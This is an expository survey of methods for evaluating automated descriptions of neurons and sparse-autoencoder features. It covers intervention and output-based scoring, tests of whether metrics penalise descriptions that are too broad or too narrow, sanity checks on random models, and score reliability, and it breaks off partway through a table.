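Some errors in neuron descriptions follow a pattern. A neuron described as responding to "small or minor changes" was about as active on words such as "major" and "significant". Of 100 neurons inspected, at least six responded to the opposite of their description. A neuron described as responding to days of the week was also active on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and was not active on days that did not follow "on". Its description included the most obvious part of the pattern but omitted the requirement that the word follow "on".

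The intervention test checks whether the neuron passes the described concept on to the output. Huang and colleagues illustrate it with a neuron described as responding to years:

1. Run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activation.
2. Run it on "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one.
3. Check whether the answer changes from 2024 to 2001.

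If the neuron encodes the year, the model should give the answer it would give if the input said "2000". The score is the share of sentence pairs for which the answer changes as expected. The researchers used 256 pairs per task, drawn only from sentences that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. Their tasks covered concepts such as numbers, verbs and locations, which together account for about 80,000 of the descriptions.

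They found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer as described, so they also swapped groups of neurons. They chose the groups by how confidently GPT-4 had linked the neurons to the concept, at random, or by how well the neurons' activations separated the concept's words from other words. On most tasks, the neurons chosen from GPT-4's descriptions had about the same effect as random ones. They had more effect than random ones on numbers, but much less than the neurons chosen by their activations.

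Redundancy could explain why single neurons failed, but not why the described groups did no better than random groups of the same size. The groups chosen by activation had an advantage because the researchers selected them using the test sentences, but they still show that the information could be found in the neurons. In the first layer, the best 20% of neurons (1,280 neurons) accounted for 80% of the layer's effect, so even a correct description of one of them would explain little of the model's behaviour.

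### Describing the effect directly

Some features are easier to describe by their effect on the model's output than by the inputs that activate them. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation. It is active where such words are likely to come next, so a description of its inputs would have to cover every kind of text that leads up to them. Its description scored only 0.6 on detection.

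For intervention scoring, the researchers strengthen a feature and show the explainer which next tokens become more probable. The explainer writes a description from ten prompts. On 30 other prompts, the model then writes up to eight tokens with the feature strengthened and up to eight without. With z for the description, the score is

average of [log p(z | text with the feature strengthened) − log p(z | ordinary text)]

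A scorer reads each text and estimates the probability of the description. If the strengthened text raises the probability of "reputation" from 0.001 to 0.02, that pair adds log 20, or about 3.0.

Features from a trained autoencoder scored higher than random ones, and correct descriptions scored higher than descriptions shuffled between features. Scores rose in later layers, which are closer to the output. The scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, so some features that look uninterpretable from their inputs have effects that are easy to describe. The two scores are for different descriptions of each feature, one of its inputs and one of its effects, so the correlation does not show that a good description of the inputs predicts the effects badly.

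Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tested that question in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. They compared ordinary descriptions, based on a feature's strongest examples, with two kinds based on its effects:

- VocabProj applies the model's final step, which turns activations into a score for every possible next token, directly to the feature's direction. A language model then describes the feature from the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens.
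- TokenChange holds the feature at a high activation on 32 random excerpts and finds the tokens whose scores change most.

The researchers then tested each description in two ways. In the input test, a language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the first five had the higher average activation. In the output test, the researchers generated one set of text while amplifying or suppressing the feature, and two more while doing the same to two random features. The description passed if a judge matched it to the feature's set, which would happen a third of the time by guessing.

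The ordinary descriptions did better on the input test, and the effect-based ones did better on the output test. The largest gaps were 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining all three methods generally gave the best results on both tests. The input test is lenient because the five contrasting sentences are unrelated to the description. For example, the description "the word stop" could easily pass the test even if the feature is active only on "don't stop".

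Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared ordinary and VocabProj descriptions for 100 features where both descriptions passed both tests. In 41% of cases the two were similar, and in 23% the VocabProj description was a more general version of the ordinary one. In another 23% they covered different aspects that made sense together. For example, one feature is active in text about business and competition and promotes the word "war", as in "trade war" and "bidding war". The remaining 13% had no clear relation. This share may be higher among features in general, since the sample excludes descriptions that failed a test.

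Such differences are unsurprising, because a language model has to predict what comes next. A feature that helps it predict may respond to one thing in the text so far and make something else more likely to come next.

Effect-based descriptions can also help find inputs that activate features that seem dead. The researchers used these descriptions and their tokens to build 1,600 prompts for each of 1,850 apparently dead features. Of these features, 62% in the residual stream and 9.1% in the feed-forward layers activated on at least one prompt. Many of the features were therefore not dead, but this is weak evidence for the descriptions, because most successes came from a single token after the start-of-text marker.

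### Strength, side effects and cost

The result of an intervention depends on its strength. If researchers amplify a feature enough, the model may repeat one word endlessly, which is easy to describe but is weak evidence about its normal behaviour. In both studies, the researchers therefore adjusted the strength until the next-token probabilities changed by a fixed amount, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used values of 0.25 and 0.5. Using 0.5 and 1 instead gave similar results on 800 features but made the text less coherent.

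Fixing the size of the effect makes features comparable, but a feature with little influence may need an activation far above its normal range to produce an effect that large. In that case, the test measures the feature's effect at an abnormally high activation, which may differ from its effect in ordinary text.

Ablation has a similar problem, because the result depends on the value that replaces a unit's activation, and zero is only one option. Morcos and colleagues found that holding units at their average activation hurt performance more than holding them at zero. Ablation can also have side effects. Zhou and colleagues found that removing a unit slightly improved accuracy on a few unrelated classes.

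VocabProj avoids these choices because it does not run the model, but it ignores whatever later layers do to the feature. It works worse in early layers and for features that are hard to express in words, such as a token's position in the text.

Descriptions based on effects take little computation to write. Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that, for all the feed-forward features of Gemma 2 2B, VocabProj needs about 140 times less computation than collecting examples that strongly activate the features, and TokenChange about 390 times less. Testing what a feature does takes more work, because the output test requires 36 generated texts per feature and a judge to read them.

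## Which metrics can tell a correct description from one too broad or too narrow

Papers that score features often don't explain why they chose one formula over another. In 2025, Oikarinen and colleagues wrote the formulas in the common form of their NeuronEval framework, then tested each one by making correct descriptions too narrow or too broad and checking whether the score fell.

### Four tests in one form

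In NeuronEval, a score is a function s(a, c) of two lists. The list a holds the feature's activation on each of n inputs, and c holds how well each input fits the description. Suppose both lists contain only 0s and 1s, and that A inputs activate the feature, C fit the description and B do both. Then recall is B / A, precision is B / C and IoU is B / (A + C − B).

When crowd workers judge only the images that activate a unit most strongly, they provide values of c only for active inputs. Their answers give A and B but not C, so the test can measure only recall. In Network Dissection, each entry of c corresponds to a pixel, and the labelled regions give all three counts. In simulation scoring, c holds the predicted activations and s is the Pearson correlation.

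Tests with generated images set the label c to 1 for images made from the description and to 0 for the control photographs. Some control photographs also fit the description, so they are wrongly labelled 0. These tests therefore need a metric that is barely affected by missing labels, which is another reason they favour narrow descriptions.

| Study | Source of c | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues (2014) | Crowd workers | Recall |
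| Bau and colleagues; Mu and Andreas | Labelled pixels | IoU |
| Huang and colleagues | Generated text and a language model | F1 |
| OpenAI | Simulator | Pearson correlation, top-and-random |
| Bricken and colleagues | Simulator | Spearman correlation, with extra active excerpts |
| Bykov and colleagues | Labelled images | AUC, with the concept as the truth |
| Kopf and colleagues | Generated images | The same AUC, and mean activation difference |

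The framework excludes scores for a feature's effect on the output and comparisons with a human-written description, such as the one used for MILAN.

### Deleting half the labels, or doubling them

Oikarinen and colleagues make a description too narrow or too broad by changing the correct labels at random:

- In the Missing Labels test, each 1 in c becomes 0 with probability 1/2.
- In the Extra Labels test, each 0 in c becomes 1 with probability C / (n − C).

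On average, the Missing Labels test halves the number of inputs that fit the description, and the Extra Labels test doubles it. For each unit, the researchers calculate

Δ = s(a, changed c) − s(a, c)

on a scale where s runs from 0 to 1. They then report the share of units for which the score drops by more than 0.001. A metric passes if this share is above 90% on both tests.

They ran the tests in eight settings, including output and hidden units of image classifiers, detectors of bird attributes, and the outputs of GPT-2 models for 500 common tokens. They also simulated ideal neurons that are active exactly where the concept is present. The table gives the averages for the real units. "Reversed" means the metric treats the concept as the truth and the activation as the prediction.

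| Metric | Score falls, Missing Labels | Score falls, Extra Labels | Weak on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 99% | 100% | – |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | – |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | – |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | – |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | – |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | Broad descriptions |
| AUC | 95% | 59% | Broad descriptions |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | Broad descriptions |
| Pearson, top-and-random | 88% | 60% | Mainly broad descriptions |
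| Precision | 46% | 100% | Narrow descriptions |
| AUC, reversed | 53% | 100% | Narrow descriptions |
| Balanced accuracy, reversed | 64% | 100% | Narrow descriptions |
| Mean activation difference | 60% | 99% | Narrow descriptions |
| Plain accuracy | 24% | 70% | Both |
| Spearman correlation | 64% | 49% | Both |
| Spearman, top-and-random | 80% | 60% | Both |
| CLIP-Dissect's formula | 96% | 59% | Unclear |
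| AUPRC, reversed | 99% | 96% | Unclear |

AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, works like the average precision that researchers used for part detectors. CLIP-Dissect's formula passes only with some settings. The reversed AUPRC fails only on ideal neurons that are active on about half of all inputs.

Precision's 46% is close to the 50% expected by chance. Deleting labels at random doesn't change precision on average, so it falls about as often as it rises.

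F1 and IoU did worse than their averages on the output units of a network trained on Places. Deleting half the labels lowered these two scores for only 57% of units, while the Pearson correlation fell for 99%. Both F1 and IoU need a threshold that separates active from inactive inputs. The threshold may have left only a few active images, in which case the overlap would be small and chance could outweigh the effect of the deleted labels.

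Combining metrics with opposite weaknesses can also work, as with recall and precision in F1. The harmonic mean of the two versions of balanced accuracy fell for more than 90% of units on both tests in the two networks where the researchers tried it.

### Why a rare feature hides a broad description

Suppose a feature is active on a share γ of all inputs and a description fits exactly those inputs. A description twice as broad fits all of them and an equal number of inactive inputs. Its scores are

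IoU = γ / 2γ = 1/2

accuracy = 1 − γ

balanced accuracy = ½ × [1 + 1 − γ / (1 − γ)] = 1 − γ / (2(1 − γ))

γ cancels out of the IoU, so the score halves however rare the feature is. In the other two metrics, the penalty shrinks as γ does. For yes-or-no predictions, the AUC equals balanced accuracy, so its penalty shrinks in the same way.

With a million texts and γ = 0.001, the feature is active on 1,000 texts, and the broad description wrongly adds another 1,000. These mistakes cut IoU to 0.5 because there are as many of them as correct texts, but they barely lower balanced accuracy because they are only about 0.1% of the 999,000 inactive texts.

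| Metric, for γ = 0.001 | Exact description | Twice as broad | Half as broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Precision | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Pearson correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Plain accuracy | 1 | 0.999 | 0.9995 |
| Balanced accuracy and AUC | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.75 |
| AUC, reversed | 1 | 0.75 | 0.9997 |
| Mean activation difference | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9995 |

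The last row leaves out the division by a standard deviation that Kopf and colleagues use.

For a feature active on a tenth of all inputs, the broad description's balanced accuracy would be 0.944, a noticeable drop. The real units show the same pattern. Each bird attribute in the tests appears in at least 5% of the photographs, and adding labels lowered the AUC for at least 91% of the attribute detectors. In an ImageNet classifier, where each class makes up 0.1% of the images, adding labels lowered the AUC for only 30% of the output units.

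AUC and balanced accuracy penalise broad descriptions, but by too little to matter in practice. When Oikarinen and colleagues lowered the smallest decrease they counted from 0.001 to 0.0001, they found that balanced accuracy decreased for 99.8% of the ImageNet units on the Extra Labels test.

### A good metric on a biased sample

Pearson correlation passes both tests when the inputs are a uniform random sample. To test top-and-random sampling, Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 random ones. As with the description "year 2000 and 2001", the mistake can lower the score only if the random half includes an input that the description gets wrong. If the description is wrong on a fraction γ of inputs, the chance of this is 1 − (1 − γ)²⁵, which is 93% for γ = 0.1, 22% for γ = 0.01 and 2.5% for γ = 0.001. In the simulations with ideal neurons, the score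 fell in 92.8%, 22.6% and 2.7% of cases.

Replacing correlation with IoU would not help. Consider a feature that is active on one in a thousand excerpts, and a description that covers all of those excerpts plus an equal number of others. In a test with 100 active and 100 random inactive excerpts, the description would wrongly cover an average of only 0.1 inactive excerpts, so its IoU would usually still be 1.

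Researchers can keep the extra active inputs if they weight them less, so that an input with ten times the usual chance of selection counts a tenth as much. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, used this weighting to run the first crowd study that measures correlation instead of recall. Having three workers check a single description against every image in the collection would have cost about $600. With weighted sampling and a better way of combining workers' answers, the researchers tested 1,000 descriptions for $720. They estimate that simpler methods would have cost $108,000 for the same accuracy.

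Five methods of writing descriptions scored low when tested on 100 units in each of two image classifiers, with average correlations between 0.12 and 0.19. The best method, Linear Explanations, chooses its concept to fit the whole range of a unit's activations. Two methods that use large language models averaged 0.12. The researchers suspect that these two write overly specific descriptions because they work from the images that activate a unit most strongly. This mistake would lower recall only if the test included weaker activations.

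The workers' mistakes probably lowered the scores too, since about 13% of their answers were wrong in a trial run. If a concept appears in one image in 1,000, a single worker with that error rate would produce about 150 false positives for every true positive. The researchers reduced this problem by combining the workers' answers with the predictions of SigLIP, a model that matches images with text. Linear Explanations also uses SigLIP to choose its concepts, which may give it an advantage. It still came first in both networks when the final labels left out SigLIP's predictions, but by a small margin.

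### Random labels and real mistakes

A real description that is too broad adds inputs related to the correct ones, not random inputs. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the Extra Labels test on the output units of an ImageNet classifier, replacing each class with the next larger category in WordNet, a database that arranges words from specific to general.

| Metric | Score falls, random extra labels | Score falls, WordNet category |
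|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 100% | 99.6% |
| IoU | 100% | 99.8% |
| Recall | 0% | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0% | 65% |
| AUC | 17% | 52% |
| Pearson, top-and-random | 47% | 70% |

They call the results essentially identical. The same metrics pass and fail, but three of the failing ones do much better with real categories. The size of the categories probably explains most of the change in balanced accuracy. Doubling a class that covers 0.1% of the images lowers balanced accuracy by about 0.0005, below the cut-off of 0.001. A WordNet category of four classes adds three times as many wrong images as correct ones and lowers balanced accuracy by about 0.0015, above the cut-off.

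These output units are also an easy case. A classifier's output probabilities add up to 1, so a unit for one breed of dog is nearly inactive when the network assigns a high probability to another breed. A hidden unit may respond weakly to many breeds, a case the check does not cover. The description "dog" is then partly right and should be penalized less than a random set of images.

For hidden units, the tests have no known correct description to start from, so Oikarinen and colleagues used the category with the highest IoU instead. This choice may favour IoU in those settings. Real descriptions can also be too broad and too narrow at once, as "days of the week" was for the GPT-2 neuron that Huang and colleagues examined, but the tests introduce only one of these errors at a time.

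### Units whose function is known

Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the metrics on units whose correct description is known from training, such as the outputs of a classifier. They scored every pairing of a unit with a concept from a list and measured how well the scores separated correct pairings from wrong ones. This measure is itself an AUPRC, which is 1 if every correct pairing scores higher than every wrong one and close to 0 if the scores are random.

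The table gives the average over ten settings and the results for two of them. One setting uses 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the other adds 400 broader categories, each with its own unit.

| Metric | Average of ten settings | 1,000 classes | Broader categories added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.877 | 1.000 | 0.940 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.904 |
| AUPRC | 0.841 | 0.999 | 0.884 |
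| F1 and IoU | 0.814 | 0.999 | 0.876 |
| Precision | 0.804 | 0.999 | 0.859 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.798 | 0.999 | 0.746 |
| AUC | 0.765 | 0.997 | 0.714 |
| Mean activation difference | 0.695 | 0.999 | 0.187 |
| Recall | 0.672 | 0.999 | 0.083 |
| Pearson, top-and-random | 0.661 | 0.999 | 0.437 |

When the list contains only separate classes, every metric in the table is nearly perfect, even recall. The metrics differ once the list includes broader alternatives. Earlier checks on output units are therefore weaker evidence than they seemed. Kopf and colleagues, for example, showed that correct class names score far higher than random ones, but almost any metric would pass that check.

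The averages also show that the label tests are only a rough guide to how well a metric performs. Precision and balanced accuracy each fail one test, yet their averages are within 0.02 of F1's. Most of the units scored are output units, so the ranking may differ for hidden units or sparse autoencoder features.

### When a passing metric still misleads

Oikarinen and colleagues present their two tests as necessary but not sufficient. Cosine similarity, for example, passes both and ranks second on the known units. But when the researchers added 1 to every activation of the bird-attribute detectors, its result on the known-unit test fell from 0.899 to 0.044, while no other metric's result changed. Adding a constant doesn't change what a unit responds to, and the next layer can cancel it. Pearson correlation avoids the problem because it subtracts the average from each list before comparing them.

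Correlation can still mislead if the test examples reveal where the feature activates. Most of Neuronpedia's stored examples are 17 tokens long and centred on the feature's strongest activation. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) predicted an activation of 1 on the ninth token and 0 everywhere else. For 500 features of GPT-2 small, these predictions had an average correlation of 0.732 with the real activations, even though they didn't use the descriptions.

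### Benchmarks built from known functions

Researchers can also use known answers to test the methods that write descriptions. For *FIND*, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark of 2,275 functions whose behaviour they specified. 1,000 take numbers, 1,000 take strings of characters, and 275 imitate parts of a language model. To imitate a neuron, the researchers had a language model judge whether a word relates to a topic, such as road transport, and used the probability of "yes" as the activation. Sixty functions respond to either of two topics, as a polysemantic neuron might.

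A method can test a function on any inputs before it writes a description. The researchers then give an evaluator the description and three examples, one from that function and two from other functions. The evaluator must pick the example that fits the description, and random guessing would be right a third of the time.

GPT-4 scored 0.56 on the functions that imitate neurons when it chose all the inputs itself, and 0.89 when it started from a list that included two relevant words. Without the list, it tended to start with common words such as "apple" and "dog", which give no information about a function that responds to, for example, arachnids.

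Like scoring on random inactive excerpts, this scoring can fail to detect that a description is too broad. If a function responds to road transport but is described as "transport", the evaluator goes wrong only when another function happens to supply something like an aeroplane. Some functions also have an exception, such as one that returns a country's capital unless the country is in Asia. GPT-4 almost always missed the exception, but its descriptions of these functions scored slightly higher than its descriptions of the same functions without exceptions. Only two of the ten test questions concerned the exception.

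Running code is a stricter test than the evaluator. GPT-4's descriptions of the string functions scored 0.82 with the evaluator, but its programs exactly reproduced only 23% of the functions. Some of that gap may come from programming errors rather than wrong descriptions.

Schwettmann and colleagues also regard success on their benchmark as necessary but not sufficient, because the benchmark doesn't test whether a method produces useful insights about real models. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists two ways to put known answers inside a network. Researchers can compile a simple program into the network's weights, or train the network so that its internal steps follow an explanation chosen in advance. Either way, they know what the parts do, but those parts may be tidier than those produced by ordinary training.

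## Scores on random models and random features

An accurate description of a feature does not show that training produced the feature. To measure how much of a score comes from training, researchers recalculate it on a null model, in which random numbers replace some or all of the learned ones. If the score barely changes, a high score is no evidence of learning. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues applied this test to saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly determined a classifier's answer. They found that some methods produced much the same map for a network with random weights as for the trained one. In Network Dissection's rotation test, which had a similar purpose, the score fell sharply.

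With sparse autoencoders, researchers can randomise the weights of either the language model or the autoencoder to test whether a score depends on what that network learned.

### Language models with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They used five versions of each model:

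- the ordinary trained model;
- the model as it was before any training, known as step 0;
- a re-randomised model, in which random numbers with the same mean and variance replace the values in each weight matrix;
- a re-randomised model that keeps its trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens as they enter and leave the network;
- a control, which keeps all the trained weights but gives every token a new random list of numbers each time it occurs.

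In the control, the network receives a different input each time a word such as "papers" appears, so no description of the text should predict a feature's activations. The researchers sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. They used Llama 3.1 70B both to describe the features and to score the descriptions with the fuzzing test, in which the scorer judges whether marked tokens fit the description.

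In the largest model, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The random versions scored relatively worse in small models such as Pythia-70M. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. Heap and colleagues also trained the autoencoders for two of the models on ten times as much text, but this did not change the pattern.

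For Pythia-1B, Heap and colleagues also tried much smaller autoencoders, with twice as many features as the residual stream has dimensions instead of 64 times as many, and four active features per token instead of 32. The reconstructions were clearly worse, but the interpretability scores stayed about the same.

The features themselves did differ. Those from random models tended to respond to one token or a few. One feature from a step-0 model, for example, was active on "papers" in texts about abrasive papers, essays and vehicle documents. Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy of a feature's activations over tokens:

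H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

Here pₜ is the share of the feature's total activation on its strongest examples that falls on token t. A feature that is active only on the token "papers" has an entropy of 0. With base-2 logarithms, a feature that divides its activation equally among eight tokens has an entropy of 3.

In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract concepts. In random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. Random-model features with higher entropy also tended to have lower interpretability scores. This relationship was weaker in the trained model, because some features responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions. Averaging the scores hides these features among the many simple ones.

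Karvonen and colleagues made a smaller comparison for SAEBench, using autoencoders with about 16,000 features on one layer of Pythia-1B. Features from the trained model scored only slightly higher on automated interpretability than features from the step-0 model. The team used detection instead of fuzzing, which may explain some of the difference from Heap's results. Gaps also look small on their scale because a judge that rejects every sequence scores 0.714.

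The gap was much larger on sparse probing. This test takes a labelled concept, such as a profession or a language, finds the feature whose average activation differs most between texts with and without it, and measures how accurately that feature alone classifies new texts. Part of the gap arose because the random model had less information for an autoencoder to find. A classifier using the whole residual stream was right 94% of the time on the trained model and 84% on the random one. But the random model's autoencoder did no better than individual numbers from the residual stream, which suggests that its features did little to isolate these concepts.

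Two other SAEBench tests gave opposite results. Spurious correlation removal (SCR), which tests whether deleting a few features can remove an unwanted bias from a classifier, favoured the trained model. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP), which tests whether deleting the features for one class leaves other classes alone, favoured the random one. Karvonen and colleagues warn that TPP scores from two different models are not comparable. Chanin audited both tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and recommends against using either to evaluate autoencoders, so sparse probing is the better evidence here.

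### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised part of the autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder has two halves. The encoder decides how active each feature is on an input, and the decoder holds the direction that each feature adds to the reconstruction. The researchers compared ordinary autoencoders with three restricted kinds:

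- A frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions, and only the encoder learns.
- A soft-frozen decoder can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
- A frozen encoder keeps the random weights that determine which inputs activate each feature. The activation thresholds and the decoder still learn.

The main experiments used the middle of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 features in each dictionary. The table gives results for the BatchTopK design with 160 active features per token. Explained variance is the share of variation in the model's activations that the reconstruction captures.

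| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

To score interpretability, Korznikov and colleagues had GPT-4o mini describe 200 features from each autoencoder and judge 50 active and 50 inactive sequences per feature. Features from fully trained autoencoders averaged 0.90. The paper's summary reports 0.87 for the baselines, and its detailed results report 0.88 for the soft-frozen decoder.

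They conclude that the baselines match fully trained autoencoders, but that conclusion depends on choosing the best baseline for each test. The 0.69 on sparse probing comes from the frozen decoder, and the 0.73 on causal editing comes from the soft-frozen decoder. Across three layers from two language models, fully trained autoencoders scored significantly higher in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing.

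The causal editing scores should also be measured from about 0.5, which is what an edit that did nothing would score. The test swaps feature values between two inputs, for instance to make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language Parisians speak. The score averages success at changing the chosen fact with success at leaving the others alone. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is therefore an improvement of about 0.05, roughly a quarter of the trained autoencoder's. In a later layer of the same model, the trained autoencoder scored 0.51, so the test could hardly have distinguished it from one with a frozen decoder.

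The interpretability result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the encoder determines when a feature is active, and both versions of the frozen decoder have a fully trained encoder. Only the frozen encoder tests whether random activation patterns look interpretable. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. The score therefore does distinguish a random encoder from a trained one, although a substantial minority of random features still score as interpretable.

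A soft-frozen direction is also less random than its cosine of 0.8 suggests. If r is the random starting direction and u is a learned direction at right angles to it, both of length 1, the autoencoder can use

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

Gemma's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, where a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any given concept. By choosing u well, the autoencoder can raise this to about 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random dictionary has practically no chance of containing a direction whose cosine with a given concept is at least 0.8, but a direction with a cosine of 0.6 may still be useful.

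Tightening the limit to 0.95 leaves at most 0.31 for the learned part. The causal editing score then fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, and the sparse probing score from 0.66 to 0.64. Scoring well on these tests therefore does not require directions close to the ones an unrestricted autoencoder would learn. This may be partly because both tests select features after training. With tens of thousands of candidates, some will be useful by chance.

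Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether unrestricted autoencoders recover known directions. They built artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some active far more often than others. Four autoencoder designs each explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true directions, while the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all from among the most frequently active. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the underlying features.

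### Untrained autoencoders on labelled photographs

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check on image models. They compared trained autoencoders with an untrained one and with random activations, using bird photographs with 312 labelled attributes and everyday scenes with 80 labelled kinds of object.

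The MonoSemanticity score, which measures how similar a feature's activating images are, hardly changed between the three conditions on either collection. The Feature Monosemanticity Score, which uses a predictor trained to link features with labelled attributes, separated the conditions for everyday scenes but not for birds. CKNNA, which measures whether images that were close together in the original network remain close together in the autoencoder, was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones. Klotz and colleagues averaged the two monosemanticity scores over every feature in a dictionary, which is not what those scores were designed for. Their result is therefore stronger evidence against using the scores to rank dictionaries than against using them to rank single features.

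Two scores that Klotz and colleagues developed did separate the conditions. To compute their matching score, they find the feature, or group of up to three features, that best fits each label by F1, then average the F1 over all labels. A group counts as active when any of its features is active. An untrained autoencoder gets some matches by chance, and more as the dictionary grows, so the researchers subtract its score when they compare dictionaries of different sizes.

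The other score, TAPAScore, uses pairs of pictures that differ in one labelled property. An image editor might turn a bird's plain belly into a striped one. The features matched to "striped" should then switch on, and those matched to "plain" should switch off:

TAPAScore = average change in features for the added property − average change in features for the removed property

If the "striped" features switch on in 60% of pairs and the "plain" features switch off in 50%, with no changes in the wrong direction, the score is 0.6 − (−0.5) = 1.1. For everyday scenes, the editor only removes objects, so the first term is zero. TAPAScore fell almost to zero for both the untrained autoencoder and the random activations.

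A score that passes this check can still be invalid in other respects. On the bird photographs, the matching score of TopK autoencoders kept rising as the dictionary grew to 2,048 features, while TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. The larger dictionaries contained features that fitted the labels better but responded less reliably when the property itself changed. Like Network Dissection, both scores also cover only labelled concepts.

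### Why random language models score well

The high scores on random language models have several possible explanations. The scores may not reflect whether a feature is meaningful. The text may contain simple structure, such as repeated words, that any network passes on. Or the autoencoder may be correctly describing a simple computation that a random network performs.

In Heap's control, scores fell close to chance when tokens lost their fixed identities, so the scoring method is at least somewhat sensitive to what features encode. But the model with random embeddings scored high without any learned information about which words are related. A word such as "papers" still enters that network as the same list of numbers every time, and the residual stream carries the list from layer to layer, so an autoencoder can learn a feature for the word.

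A short calculation shows why random weights need not destroy such structure. Suppose the activations x are a sum of a few active causes z, each with its own direction in a matrix D, plus some noise e. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

x = Dz + e

Wx = (WD)z + We

The directions change from D to WD, but the same few causes are active. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, so Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small random network. The output became easier to represent with few active features, even when the input was pure noise. Random networks may therefore add sparse structure as well as preserve it, and they leave open which effect matters more in language models. The control also started from noise, but its features were not interpretable, so sparse structure alone does not seem to be enough for a high score.

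Passing on the identity of a word is a simple computation, so the last two readings are compatible. If a feature is active on "papers" and is described that way, the description is right and deserves its score, but the score is not evidence that the model has learned an abstract concept. Some descriptions of features in random models are also wrong. Llama described one feature as nouns for people or entities with authority over something, but it was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark".

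Simple structure in the input is less help in chess. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which autoencoders recovered much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. They point out that a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare or correspond to any single token.

Researchers could separate word detectors from more abstract features in language models by reporting scores at each level of entropy. They could also compare each description with a lookup table like OpenAI's. The table would predict a single-word feature's activations almost perfectly, so a description could improve on it very little.

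## How much scores depend on the test set-up

Anyone who scores a feature has to choose a collection of text, excerpts from it, a model to write the description and the wording of that description. If these choices change the score a lot, the score has low reliability, and a difference between two papers' scores may come from the choices rather than the features. Reliability is separate from validity, which is whether a score measures what it is supposed to measure. A kitchen scale that always reads 100 grams too high is reliable but not valid.

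### Changing one choice at a time

In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Sinie van der Ben and colleagues measured the reliability of four scores for sparse autoencoders trained on two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. The scores were simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity, which is high if the excerpts that activate a feature most strongly fit its description. The researchers used between 100 and 267 features per experiment and varied one choice at a time:

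- the text collection, which was the Pile (a broad mixture), C4 (web pages), Wikipedia or computer code;
- the draw, meaning a random selection of ten excerpts from the 100 that activate the feature most strongly, repeated five times;
- the explainer, either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini;
- the wording, either the original description or one of three paraphrases.

Their main measure is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, describe it as the variance of interest divided by the total variance. For interpretability scores, this gives

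ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

The variance within features is how much a single feature's score changes when researchers repeat the test. An ICC of 1 means that every feature gets the same score each time. An ICC near 0 means that a feature's score in one test barely predicts its score in the next. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. Van der Ben and colleagues call values below 0.5 poor and values of at least 0.75 good. Each table cell gives the result for Pythia, then Apertus.

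| Choice varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
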